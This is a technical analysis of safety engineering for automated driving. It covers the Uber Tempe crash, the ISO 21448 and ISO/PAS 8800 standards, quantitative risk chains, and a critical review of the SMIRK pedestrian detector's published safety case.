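The pause probably mattered less than it seems to. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and the rate at which it could increase to 5 m/s³, so the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to reach the full permitted force, and only 1.2 seconds were left before impact. By a rough calculation, braking immediately within those limits would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 57 km/h. The four seconds before the pause mattered more, because the software was detecting an object but had not correctly predicted its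 path.

The Volvo also had factory-fitted emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for prioritising competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The factory system avoided the crash in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. These results are probably optimistic because the simulation assumed ideal sensors, but when a British test centre reproduced the scene with a dummy, a standard XC90 either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

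The operator was the last safeguard. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react in time.

### Sorting the causes

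| Contribution | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A broken part, or software departing from its design | Malfunction | Investigators found none |
| Unstable classification that never settled on "pedestrian" | Performance insufficiency | The classifier had the right task but could not do it reliably |
| Loss of tracking history after each new classification | Specification insufficiency | The software worked as designed |
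| No expectation of people crossing outside crosswalks | Specification insufficiency | The design left out ordinary behaviour |
| The one-second pause, and no hard braking to soften an impact | Specification insufficiency | Uber chose both deliberately |
| Factory emergency braking switched off | Specification insufficiency | The design removed a safeguard without fully replacing it |
| Operator watching a phone | Foreseeable misuse | Uber had a rule against it and had caught others breaking it |
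| One operator per car, rare checks, no formal safety plan | Organisational failure | Managers controlled all three |

Some of these entries are debatable. Switching off the factory braking was also an organisational decision, since managers could have delayed testing until the radars were made compatible, as they were after the crash. According to ISO's 2021 draft of the standard, functional insufficiencies could be called systematic faults, which ISO 26262 covers, but they need a different remedy. A programmer who checked Uber's software against its design would have found that it discarded the tracking history as specified, and would have had no reason to change it.

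The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors. That order is not very helpful to designers, because the NTSB itself concludes from research that humans are very poor at watching automation for failures and get worse as failures become rarer. Uber rarely reviewed the recordings from its operator-facing cameras, yet it had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018. About five months before the crash, it had replaced its two-person crews with single operators.

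### What ISO 21448 covers

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), defines the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) likens the automated driving system to a driver. In this analogy, ISO 21448 governs the safety of the driver, and ISO 26262 governs the safety of the car's more traditional electronics.

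Work on the standard began in 2016. ISO's preliminary version (2019) appeared ten months after the Tempe crash and was mainly for Levels 1 and 2. The full standard, published in June 2022, covers all levels of driving automation and adds a clause on what manufacturers must do once the cars are in use. It applies to functions that need a correct picture of the vehicle's surroundings from complex sensors and algorithms, and its introduction describes the typical causes of trouble as particularly relevant to machine learning. It excludes security attacks and deliberate abuse, such as using an artificial hand to fool a steering wheel sensor. It also covers only series-production vehicles, so it would not strictly have applied to Uber's prototype, but its concepts fit the crash well.

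The most important of these concepts is the triggering condition, a circumstance in traffic that exposes an insufficiency. In Tempe, this was a person pushing a bicycle across the road away from a crosswalk. It exposed the weak classifier and the gaps in the specification, and as a result the SUV kept going, which was the hazardous behaviour. The same software could have driven on an empty road for years without exposing either weakness.

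Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) point out in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* that several definitions in ISO 21448 depend on "hazardous behaviour", a term the standard never defines. Defining the term by its causes would be circular, since the definitions of those causes already use it. Putze and colleagues propose "behaviour of the functionality which can lead to a hazard", where "hazard" means a potential source of harm.

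### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 divides all traffic scenarios into four areas by whether developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. The examples here are illustrations based on the Tempe system.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian uses a marked crosswalk | Area 2: a pedestrian crosses elsewhere, and the software has no goal for them |
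| Unknown | Area 4: the car meets a carnival float that no test included, and stops correctly | Area 3: a person with a bicycle makes the classification change every few tenths of a second |

Developers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can test the scenarios in Area 2 and move them to Area 1 by correcting the system's response. They first have to discover the scenarios in Area 3, for instance through long drives in ordinary traffic, and each one they discover moves to Area 2.

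Herzberg's crossing was largely an Area 2 scenario, meaning one that is known and hazardous. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told the NTSB that they routinely saw people do so. The fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Uber may not have known that a bicycle at someone's side made the classifier unstable, but it could have foreseen the crossing itself without any further driving.

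The standard arranges the work as a loop:

1. Engineers specify the function and its design.
2. They identify hazardous behaviour and set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk.
3. They search for functional insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them.
4. If the risk is too high, they modify the function and return to the specification.
5. Otherwise they plan the tests, then evaluate known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones.
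6. They review the evidence and argue for or against release.
7. After release, they monitor the cars in traffic and begin again if new problems appear.

Uber's changes after the crash resemble one pass through this loop, except that a death, rather than the search in step 3, revealed the hazard. Uber changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, keep the history of reclassified objects and act without the pause. It also restricted the function by limiting testing, when it resumed in December 2018, to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a maximum of 40 km/h. To reduce misuse, Uber brought back the second person and installed a camera system that chimes when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds.

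According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through newer software. This version recognised a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and began to brake in time to prevent the crash. Uber ran the simulation itself and knew which scenario the software had to handle, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would perform at other crossings. It does suggest that the sensors had supplied enough information on the night to avoid the crash.

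### How much remaining risk is acceptable

As with the hands-off function, ISO 21448 requires an acceptance criterion in step 2 whenever a hazard's severity and controllability are both rated above zero, however rare the situation. It does not use ASILs in this step. Putze and colleagues regard this simplification as a step backwards from ISO 26262, because ISO 21448 gives no general reason for leaving out exposure and treating severity and controllability as yes-or-no questions.

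The standard refers to four established principles for setting the criterion:

- ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable): developers reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost far more than it is worth.
- GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"): the new system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one.
- MEM (minimum endogenous mortality): the new system must not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group that is least likely to die.
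- Positive risk balance: the system must prevent more harm than it causes.

The choice matters because the principles need different data and can give different answers. A driving system that prevents 100 deaths among car occupants and causes 20 among pedestrians has a positive risk balance. Under ALARP, its developers would still have to prevent those 20 deaths as far as they reasonably could.

### From a trigger to a rate of harm

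ISO 21448 permits purely qualitative criteria, but its annexes also show how to use quantitative ones. One example is automatic emergency braking that reacts to a false alarm and causes a rear-end collision. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation. If all vehicles together travel a distance M in a year and have A rear-end collisions, the average distance between collisions is B = M/A. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 200,000 collisions, B is 3 million kilometres, and unneeded braking must not occur more than once in that distance.

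Uber was worried about braking for false alarms. With a numerical limit on false alarms, its engineers could have weighed them against missed pedestrians. Instead, Uber used a fixed pause, which delayed braking whether or not the hazard was real.

Since most unneeded braking does not end in a collision, the limit is stricter than necessary. Annex C.2 therefore breaks the accepted rate of harm, A_H, into factors:

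A_H = R_HB × P(E|HB) × P(C|E) × P(S|C)

Here R_HB is the tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour. P(E|HB) is the probability that the behaviour occurs where it can harm someone, P(C|E) the probability that nobody can then control the situation, and P(S|C) the probability that the harm reaches a given severity. Annex C.6.3.2 goes one step further back and calculates the rate of hazardous behaviour from its trigger:

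R_HB = rate of the trigger × P(HB|trigger)

Betschinske and colleagues trace this second step to *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*. Together, the two formulas connect a circumstance on the road to an injury.

Suppose a car meets a person pushing a bicycle across the road once every 1,000 km. It fails to respond in one such encounter in 1,000, and in one failure in ten nothing else averts the harm. The expected rate of harm is then

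1/1,000 km × 1/1,000 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000 km

or one harmful event per 10 million kilometres. The last factor, one in ten, combines the annex's three conditional probabilities, which might be 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5. For a single car, the result means several human lifetimes of driving. A fleet of 100,000 cars that each travel 10,000 km a year would cause 100 such events annually.

Engineers can also work backwards through the chain. If they accept only one harmful event per 100 million kilometres and the other factors stay the same, the car can fail in at most one encounter in 10,000. They could also restrict the operational design domain to make the trigger rarer, or add a second system that averts more of the failures.

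The chain also makes testing easier, because engineers can gather evidence for each factor separately. They can use traffic recordings to estimate how often the trigger occurs, and stage thousands of encounters on a test track or in simulation instead of driving 1,000 km for each. However, the uncertainties add up, so if engineers are 97.5% confident in each of two factors, they can claim only 95% confidence in the product of the two. The staged encounters must also resemble real ones. Betschinske and colleagues found no method that could fully replace driving on real roads, even though proving such low rates that way requires very long distances.

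Putze and colleagues have three objections to the formula in Annex C.2. First, each probability should depend on everything earlier in the chain. The chance that a crash is severe, for example, depends on which hazardous behaviour led to it as well as on whether anyone could control the situation. Second, the same harm can arise in many ways, and the formula covers only one. They replace it with a sum over all known combinations of trigger (T), hazardous behaviour (B) and hazardous event (E):

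P(harm) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(harm|E,B,T)

With 20 triggers that each have the figures from the example, the total could reach one harmful event per 500,000 km.

The third objection is that the factors depend on the system itself. Putze and colleagues use the example of ice falling from a truck, which a car encounters more often if its software tends to choose motorways or follow other vehicles. In the Tempe case, an engineer might have assumed that the operator would avert nine failures in ten, but an operator who looks down for a third of the drive can hardly achieve that. Since people watch less carefully when automation seldom fails, making failures rarer can also reduce the share that the operator averts. Multiplying the new value of the second factor by the old value of the third would then overstate the gain in safety.

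### What remains open for learned components

The chain ends with a requirement for the car as a whole, such as no more than one failure in 10,000 encounters. Developers of a learned component need to know how often their model may miss a person in an image and which images to collect, but the formula does not provide either. ISO's 2021 draft covers machine learning in about six pages of an informative annex, which contains guidance but no binding requirements.

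No fixed factor converts a detector's error rate per image into the car's failure rate, because errors in successive images may be related. Suppose a detector misses a person in one image in ten, and the car fails only if this happens in four images in a row. If the errors are independent, the probability of failure is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, and the detector seems just good enough. But successive images show the same person in the same clothes and light, so whatever caused the first miss will probably cause the next three. In the worst case, the car fails in almost one encounter in ten. A requirement for single images therefore needs a second requirement for how errors cluster over time.

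A high detection rate would have been falsely reassuring in Tempe. The sensors tracked an object almost continuously, but its classification kept changing and the next piece of software mishandled each change, so the car's prediction remained wrong. Requirements on the training data are even harder to set, because no formula converts a target of one failure in 10,000 encounters into how many pictures of people pushing bicycles at night are needed. The developers of SMIRK, a pedestrian detector with a published safety case, had to set such model-level requirements themselves.

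The list of triggers may also be incomplete. The sum that Putze and colleagues propose is valid only if all harm arises from combinations that engineers have identified, because the calculated risk leaves out any harm caused by a trigger missing from the list. In *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, Warg and colleagues (2020) similarly argue that an automated driving system may face too many relevant situations for anyone to list in the hazard analysis that ISO 26262 requires. They suggest setting a maximum frequency for each class of consequence instead. This gives engineers a complete set of targets, but they still need evidence that unlisted situations won't cause the system to exceed these limits.

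Test driving can provide some of this evidence. If testers found five unlisted triggers in the last million kilometres, the list is clearly unfinished, and they will probably find a few more in the next million. Even if they found none, rarer triggers may still exist, and a fleet that drives a billion kilometres a year will encounter many of them.

With a learned component, engineers may also be unable to describe a trigger after they have found it. "Pedestrian outside a crosswalk" is easy to write down, but a network may fail on a combination of posture, background and light that has no name. Retraining can remove that weakness and introduce others, so a list of triggers for one version of the model may be incomplete for the next.

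## SMIRK, a learned pedestrian detector with a published safety case

SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that exists only in a driving simulator. Researchers and engineers in Sweden built it to publish a complete safety case for its learned component, along with the code, images and test records. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) say they believe this safety case was the first of its kind for a driver assistance system that anyone could inspect in full. ISO/PAS 8800, with its rules for data and evidence, did not yet exist.

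The team followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines a development process with ready-made patterns for the safety argument. The process has six stages (scoping, requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment) and produces 34 items of evidence.

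### How SMIRK decides to brake

1. The radar tracks an object ahead, and a program calculates the time to collision. If this is under four seconds, the next steps follow.
2. A neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian and draws a box around any it finds. The network is YOLOv5s, an open-source detector with about 7.5 million parameters.
3. A monitor checks whether the contents of the box resemble the training images.
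4. A conventional program applies rules of common sense, such as that pedestrians do not fly.
5. If nothing speaks against it, the car brakes with full force.

The monitor performs out-of-distribution detection, recognising inputs unlike those in the training data. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into far fewer numbers and then reconstructs it. An autoencoder trained on pedestrians reconstructs similar pedestrians well and unfamiliar objects badly, so a large difference between the original and the reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar object. SMIRK then rejects the object and, under the policy "once an anomaly, always an anomaly", ignores it for the rest of the encounter. SMIRK switches the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable at that range.

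SMIRK's operational design domain covers only a single-lane country road through open fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead, with the car travelling at up to 70 km/h. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. Borg and colleagues place SMIRK at SAE Level 1, although SAE International puts momentary emergency braking at Level 0.

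### Scoping: two hazards and a generous definition of "imminent"

The scoping stage connects the learned component to the hazards of the whole car. In a workshop, the team identified two, that SMIRK might miss a pedestrian and that it might brake for something else, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, because the driver can brake, and ghost braking as severe and almost impossible to control. From this they derived one system requirement, that SMIRK brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent.

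The objection to the controllability rating in the Qualcomm example also applies to SMIRK's rating for missed pedestrians. Drivers who are watching the road will usually brake before they need SMIRK, so the system matters most for drivers who are not watching, and they are the least able to compensate when it misses a pedestrian.

The definition of "imminent" is also questionable, because the four-second threshold, taken from an earlier research system, makes SMIRK brake very early. In one simulated test, the car never came closer than 36 metres to the pedestrian. A driver on a real road might well consider that ghost braking.

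### Requirements: where the numbers came from

The second stage claims that the requirements for the model are a valid translation of the requirement for the system. These are the measurable ones:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% |
| Misses in sequence, within 80 m | In 99% of sequences of five images, at most one miss |
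| Position of the pedestrian, within 80 m | Correct to within 50 cm |
| Speed of the software | At least 10 images per second |

Under four further requirements, the component must work in every situation within the domain and for pedestrians of any size, appearance or upright pose. The evidence is that reviewers from the partner organisations inspected the whole specification, first individually and then together.

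The SMIRK team adapted most of the requirements from Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi's *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (2020), and took the 93% from an example in the AMLAS guidance. They checked that their system could work with these numbers but did not derive them from an acceptable rate of injuries. By comparison, Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* gives a detection rate above 99% as an example of the usual safety expectations, and adds that current networks do not meet them.

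### From braking distance to missed images

Borg and colleagues checked the four-second threshold against braking distances but do not publish the calculation. It is easy to reconstruct for a dry road, assuming the car brakes at 7 m/s²:

1. **Braking distance.** At 70 km/h the car travels 19.4 metres a second, so it needs v²/2a = 19.4²/(2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres to stop.
2. **Detection range.** In four seconds the car travels 78 metres, which probably explains the 80 metres in the requirements.
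3. **Time to spare.** The difference between 78 and 27 metres is 51 metres, or 2.6 seconds at full speed.
4. **Images to spare.** At ten images a second, the car takes 26 images in that time.

If a pedestrian is in the car's path from 78 metres away, SMIRK could therefore miss them in 26 successive images and still just stop in time. If someone steps out 37 metres ahead, the car has only 10 metres to spare, which is enough for five images. A system that waits for four matching detections before it brakes could then miss the person in only one of those images, which is the limit the sequence requirement sets. SMIRK brakes after a single detection, so the requirement suits a more cautious design than the one the team built.

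### Data: many images of few people

The claim at the third stage is that the data are relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Scripts generated all the images in the simulator, which also supplied the correct position of every pedestrian. The team put each of eight human figures through 616 scenarios with different speeds, angles and distances. They added 100 scenarios in which simple geometric shapes cross the road.

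| Data set | Human figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | Sphere, cone |
| Verification | Woman in business clothes, boy, male construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

The model never saw the verification figures during training, which makes the tests much harder to pass by memorising. Automated checks confirmed that the images covered the intended distances, positions and box sizes.

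The verification set has 208,884 images, but that number is misleading because they show only three people and two shapes. Another 100,000 images of the same three people would reveal little about how SMIRK detects a fourth. Children make up 12.5% of the figures, close to their 12% share of pedestrian deaths in Sweden, but the same boy is used for all of them.

Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator offers few useful examples of things other than pedestrians, because nothing appears on the road unless a script puts it there. A network that can tell people from cones and cubes may still brake for a deer or a signpost. The car also stood still while the simulator recorded the images, although SMIRK is meant for a car approaching a pedestrian.

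### Learning: a threshold that did not transfer

At the fourth stage, the developers argue that their model type and settings are suitable. Their evidence is a development log and the results on the internal test data. They trained the detector from scratch in ten passes through the training images, mostly with default settings.

SMIRK's developers themselves set the confidence above which a detection counts, choosing 0.448. At that threshold, SMIRK made false detections in 0.1% of the validation images, which were development data held back from training. The rate on the internal test data was 0.42%. The validation images showed the same three figures and the same cylinder as the training images, so they were a poor guide to how SMIRK would handle cones and spheres.

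With the monitor switched on, the rate fell to 0.012%. The developers had first given the monitor the whole image, but the background outweighed the differences between a pedestrian and a cone. They eventually gave it only the contents of the detector's box, stretched to a standard shape.

### Verification: the price of the monitor

Engineers who had not helped develop the model ran the fifth-stage tests on the verification data. A detection counted as correct if the predicted and true boxes overlapped by at least half of their combined area.

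| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm. Two or more misses occurred in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the 3% the test allowed but above the 1% limit in the written requirement. The team's conclusion that SMIRK with its monitor met all the requirements therefore does not quite hold.

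The first row, however, understates SMIRK's detection rate. The team divided the correct detections by all images, including 5,880 without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would have scored only 96.3%. Among images that show a pedestrian, the detection rate is 99.9% for the detector alone and 98.0% with the monitor.

Within 80 metres, the monitor removed 307 false detections but also rejected 2,762 correct ones. About half of the detector's false detections were children whose bounding boxes fitted badly, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that braking for them would have been right.

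All the wrongly rejected pedestrians were within 50 metres, and about 92% of them were the construction worker. He was the only man in the verification data, and the training data contained no one in work clothes. The published tables do not show his results by distance, but they allow an estimate. He should appear in about 29,000 of the images within 50 metres, and the monitor rejected about 2,550 of these, or roughly 9%. SMIRK therefore seems to exceed the 7% limit on missed pedestrians for the construction worker.

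If the monitor classifies a real person as unfamiliar, SMIRK does not brake. Because of its policy on anomalies, one wrong rejection can also prevent braking for the whole encounter. This may not matter at high speed, since SMIRK usually starts to brake before the person is within 50 metres. Below 45 km/h, however, it does not take a person crossing the road into account until they are within that distance.

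SMIRK performs worst on pedestrians who are entering or leaving the camera's view, so that their bounding box touches the edge of the image. The detector alone missed 16% of them, and the detector with the monitor missed 22%, about three times the limit for pedestrians within 50 metres. The team recorded this weakness in a log of erroneous behaviour but still considered the requirements met for the data as a whole. A strict reviewer would probably disagree, because one requirement is adequate performance in every situation within the domain.

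### Why misses come in runs

The verification results also put a number on how strongly misses in successive images are related. Within 80 metres, the detector alone missed p = 0.138% of pedestrians. If each miss were independent of the last, the probability of two or more misses in five images would be about

10p² = 10 × 0.00138² ≈ 0.0019%

because there are ten ways to choose two images out of five. The observed share was 0.13%, about 70 times as high. With the monitor, the calculation gives 0.37% and the tests found 2.3%, which is still six times as much.

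Much of this happens because a person entering the camera's view is only partly visible at the edge of the image for several frames in a row. Clothing that the monitor flags as unfamiliar stays unfamiliar for even longer. The ratios might differ for a moving car, because the person grows larger from one frame to the next, but there is no reason to expect independence there either.

### Deployment: 25 encounters in the simulator

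The last stage put the model into the complete system. Six properties, such as the pedestrian's starting point and the speed of the car, had 2,430 possible combinations of values. The team selected 25 scenarios so that every pair of values occurred at least once, and added 13 with geometric shapes. They then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10%.

SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the geometric shapes. It avoided a collision in 23 of the 25 original pedestrian scenarios. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 metres away, and the car slowed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact.

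The other collision is harder to explain. The pedestrian started 20 metres from the car and ran towards it at 3 m/s while the car was travelling at 16 m/s. That left about a second before impact, enough for hard braking to cut the car's speed by at least 7 m/s, but the car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. The test recorded no delay between the radar's first warning and the brake command, so either the warning came late or the brakes responded late. Both collisions still counted as passes, because the test checked only whether SMIRK had started to brake.

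Two runs in the records are also puzzling. The pedestrian should have started less than 25 metres from the car, but the smallest distance during the run was 32 metres in one and 33 in the other. An assessor would want to see the raw data for both.

Even without such doubts, 50 pedestrian runs are a small number. If they were a random sample of encounters and SMIRK braked in every one, its true rate of failing to brake could still be almost 6%, at 95% confidence.

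### Linking missed objects to crashes

SMIRK's argument fills in a kind of structure that earlier papers had outlined. Burton, Gauerhof and Heinzemann (2017), in *Making the Case for Safety of Machine Learning in Highly Automated Driving*, used an early version of this structure to show how functional insufficiencies in image-recognition networks could threaten safety and what types of evidence might help. Burton, Gauerhof and Hawkins (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, examined how trustworthy such evidence is.

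Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, objected that the 2017 structure was only high-level and that later work offered no general method for linking a detector's errors to crash risk. The same criticism applies to SMIRK, since its safety case includes no estimate of how many injuries a 7% miss rate would cause.

They work through the case of a car that approaches a stopped vehicle at 40 km/h, using a detector that finds objects in lidar data:

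1. Physics and simulation show that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds causes a crash. At ten frames a second, that is five frames.
2. The tracking software remembers a vehicle until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, so a crash takes at least 14 misses.
3. The approach lasts at most 55 frames. If p is the probability of a miss in one frame and misses are independent, the probability of 14 or more is

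   Σ C(55, l) pˡ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ, summed from l = 14 to 55

4. Allowing for sampling error, p is at most 6.7% in ordinary scenes and 11% in crowded ones. Weighted by how often each kind of scene occurs, the probability of a crash is at most one in 10,000 encounters.

Salay and colleagues assume an encounter every 500 metres, so the result permits one crash in about 5,000 km. That rate would be unacceptable in a finished car, but it is an upper bound based on cautious assumptions. Nearly 90% of it comes from crowded scenes, for which they had only 67 test images. The measured miss rate was slightly lower in those scenes than in ordinary ones, and the bound is higher only because the sample is so small. The developers therefore need more images of crowded streets before they need a better detector.

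The weak point is step 3. The team admits that independence fails for unusual vehicles, which the detector may miss in every frame. If the detector missed one stopped vehicle in 1,000 this way, the car would crash in one encounter in 1,000, ten times the calculated bound. SMIRK's test data suggest that the same problem affects pedestrian detection.

### What the case does not claim, and what came later

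Borg and colleagues say that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle. They expect the requirements to carry over to real cars better than the data or the deployment tests. The simulated radar is crude, with one signature for all pedestrians and another for all the shapes. In earlier work, members of the team found that very similar scenarios can give considerably different results in two simulators.

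The project's industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most traces of who contributed what. The team accepts that this weakens the safety case. Concern about liability may also help explain why SMIRK, which will only ever run in simulation, has a more open safety case than cars on sale to the public.

Later work extends published safety arguments to more kinds of learned components. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) lists cases for the software that predicts other road users' paths in Baidu's Apollo system and for vehicles that learn by trial and error. Its own contribution concerns cars that follow instructions in ordinary language. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* describes a similar life cycle for detecting people in industrial settings, and Feifel's doctoral thesis (2025) on safety arguments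 for camera-based detection covers pedestrians on the road.

A safety case could also estimate reliability more realistically than SMIRK's does. SMIRK's test scenarios form an even grid, in which a pedestrian who runs diagonally counts as much as one who walks straight across. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that a model misclassifies a random input by weighting inputs by how often they occur in use and including evidence of how the model reacts to small changes in each. They tested the method on simulated underwater vehicles and a real ground vehicle. Applying it to a pedestrian detector would first require data on how often people run diagonally across country roads.

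## ISO/PAS 8800, the specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles

SMIRK's developers followed a university's method because the car industry then had little guidance of its own on machine learning beyond a few non-binding pages in ISO 21448. In December 2024, ISO published a 172-page specification, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. It applies to safety-related systems that use AI in series-production vehicles other than mopeds. It concentrates on machine learning but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail.

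PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document ISO publishes when an industry needs rules sooner than ISO could complete a full International Standard. Publishing a PAS requires less agreement than publishing a full standard, and ISO must convert it into another type of document or withdraw it within six years. A company can claim conformity with a PAS, but using one is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

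In the introduction, ISO explains that uses of AI differ too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements to ensure an acceptably low risk. The document instead gives principles for building a separate assurance argument for each project. Engineers are therefore unlikely to find in it the detection rate that a pedestrian detector needs.

### Which document governs which part

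ISO/PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 for AI malfunctions and extends ISO 21448 for AI's functional insufficiencies. Those two standards still cover hazard analysis, so engineers must know what could go wrong with the whole car before they work on the AI.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how the documents fit together, using the example of a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery.

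| Part | Meaning | In the battery example | Governing document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | The whole vehicle function | Battery management | ISO 26262 |
| AI system | An element with one or more AI components | The charge estimator | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| AI model | The part that draws conclusions from inputs | The trained network and its weights | ISO/PAS 8800 |
| AI component that is not a model | Processing before or after the model | The program that scales the measurements | ISO 26262 |
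| Element without AI | Conventional hardware or software | The monitor that can block an estimate | ISO 26262 |

The boundary is less clear in practice because the scaling program is conventional code but must use the same minimum and maximum values that the developers used in training. A programmer who changes one of these values to fix an apparent error, without retraining the network, could spoil every estimate.

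The battery estimator does not need ISO 21448, because it has no complex sensors such as cameras or radar. A pedestrian detector needs all three documents. ISO/PAS 8800 also covers AI used as a safety mechanism, which would include a monitor like SMIRK's autoencoder. For AI outside the vehicle, such as in a data centre that analyses fleet reports, it covers how the AI interacts with the car but not how the AI is developed.

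### Requirements for the AI system

The life cycle begins with the safety requirements that the system's designers have assigned to the AI. Developers refine these into requirements they can test, using a description of the possible inputs and desired properties such as robustness. Abbaspour and colleagues demonstrate this for the learned component that judges whether a road is suitable for hands-off driving, the one with the questionable QM rating. Besides the limits on accuracy and confidence, they derive these requirements:

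- **Robustness:** accuracy falls by less than 1% when the satellite position is wrong by up to 5 metres, the images are blurred or noisy, or there is light to moderate rain or fog.
- **Even performance:** accuracy differs by no more than 2% between urban, suburban and rural areas, and between wet and dry roads.
- **Missing data:** if one type of sensor supplies no valid data for 200 milliseconds, the software changes how much weight it gives the others. If the combined confidence then stays below 0.75 for 100 milliseconds, the car reduces its speed and alerts the driver.
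- **Drift:** if the estimated position drifts more than 3 metres from the map within 30 seconds, the car alerts the driver and slows to 10 km/h or less.
- **Maps:** the car updates its map every 24 hours. Without an update, full automation stays off until the car gets one or an offline map with at least 95% overlap confirms the area.

A tester can check all of these, which is an improvement on "recognise a suitable road". But the drift requirement creates a new hazard, because a car that slows to 10 km/h on a motorway due to a positioning error endangers the traffic behind it. Engineers would have to take that requirement back to the hazard analysis for the whole vehicle, which ISO/PAS 8800 leaves to the other standards.

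The requirements may also change later. If developers cannot find suitable data or the model does not generalise well enough, the designers of the surrounding system can restrict the operating conditions or add another sensor. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest tightening limits when tests show too much risk, such as by raising the minimum confidence from 0.80 to 0.85. The higher threshold would also interrupt the driver more often on suitable roads.

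### Choosing the technology and architecture

Developers next have to justify the type of AI and the design around it. A conventional battery estimator adds up the charge flowing in and out and combines the total with voltage measurements and a physical model. A neural network can capture the battery's irregular behaviour better, but it is hard to see how it reaches its estimates. If it underestimates the charge, the car may overcharge the battery. The battery could then overheat or release gas into the passenger compartment, which Skoglund and colleagues treat as the most severe hazard.

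The team therefore adds a conventional monitor that checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. As with monitors under ISO 26262, the AI component remains responsible for any failure the monitor cannot catch. The team needs evidence on three further points: whether the system detects estimates that get stuck or oscillate during driving, gives the expected answers to fixed test patterns, and handles out-of-range inputs.

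### Data requirements

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset almost like a component with its own life cycle. Developers analyse how gaps in the data could cause harm, write requirements for the data, and design and build the dataset. They then verify that it meets its requirements, validate that it suits its purpose, and maintain it. They also have to link each safety requirement for the AI to the corresponding data requirements in both directions. They can then see which images support a given requirement, and which requirements lose support if some images turn out to be faulty.

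In the battery example, Skoglund and colleagues used an existing network trained on six mixed discharge cycles of one type of battery cell, and their setup used data recorded at 25°C. The training data contained no charging cycles, although the most severe hazard arises during charging. The team expects the results to be illustrative for charging too, which is reasonable for a demonstration but would not be enough for a car. A data requirement could call for charging and discharging between −20 and 50°C, with both new and aged cells. A dataset that met this requirement could still become outdated, for example after a change of supplier or once the fleet's batteries are older than any in the tests.

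An analysis of the dataset might also have helped SMIRK. Someone asking which pedestrians were missing from the training images could have identified the construction worker before the final tests, but only if they had thought of that case.

### Verification with deliberate faults

Developers verify the model, the components around it and the complete AI system, then validate the system in the vehicle. Skoglund and colleagues recommend combining conventional tests with methods for learned components, such as statistical tests, searches for inputs that produce errors, and tests with disturbed inputs.

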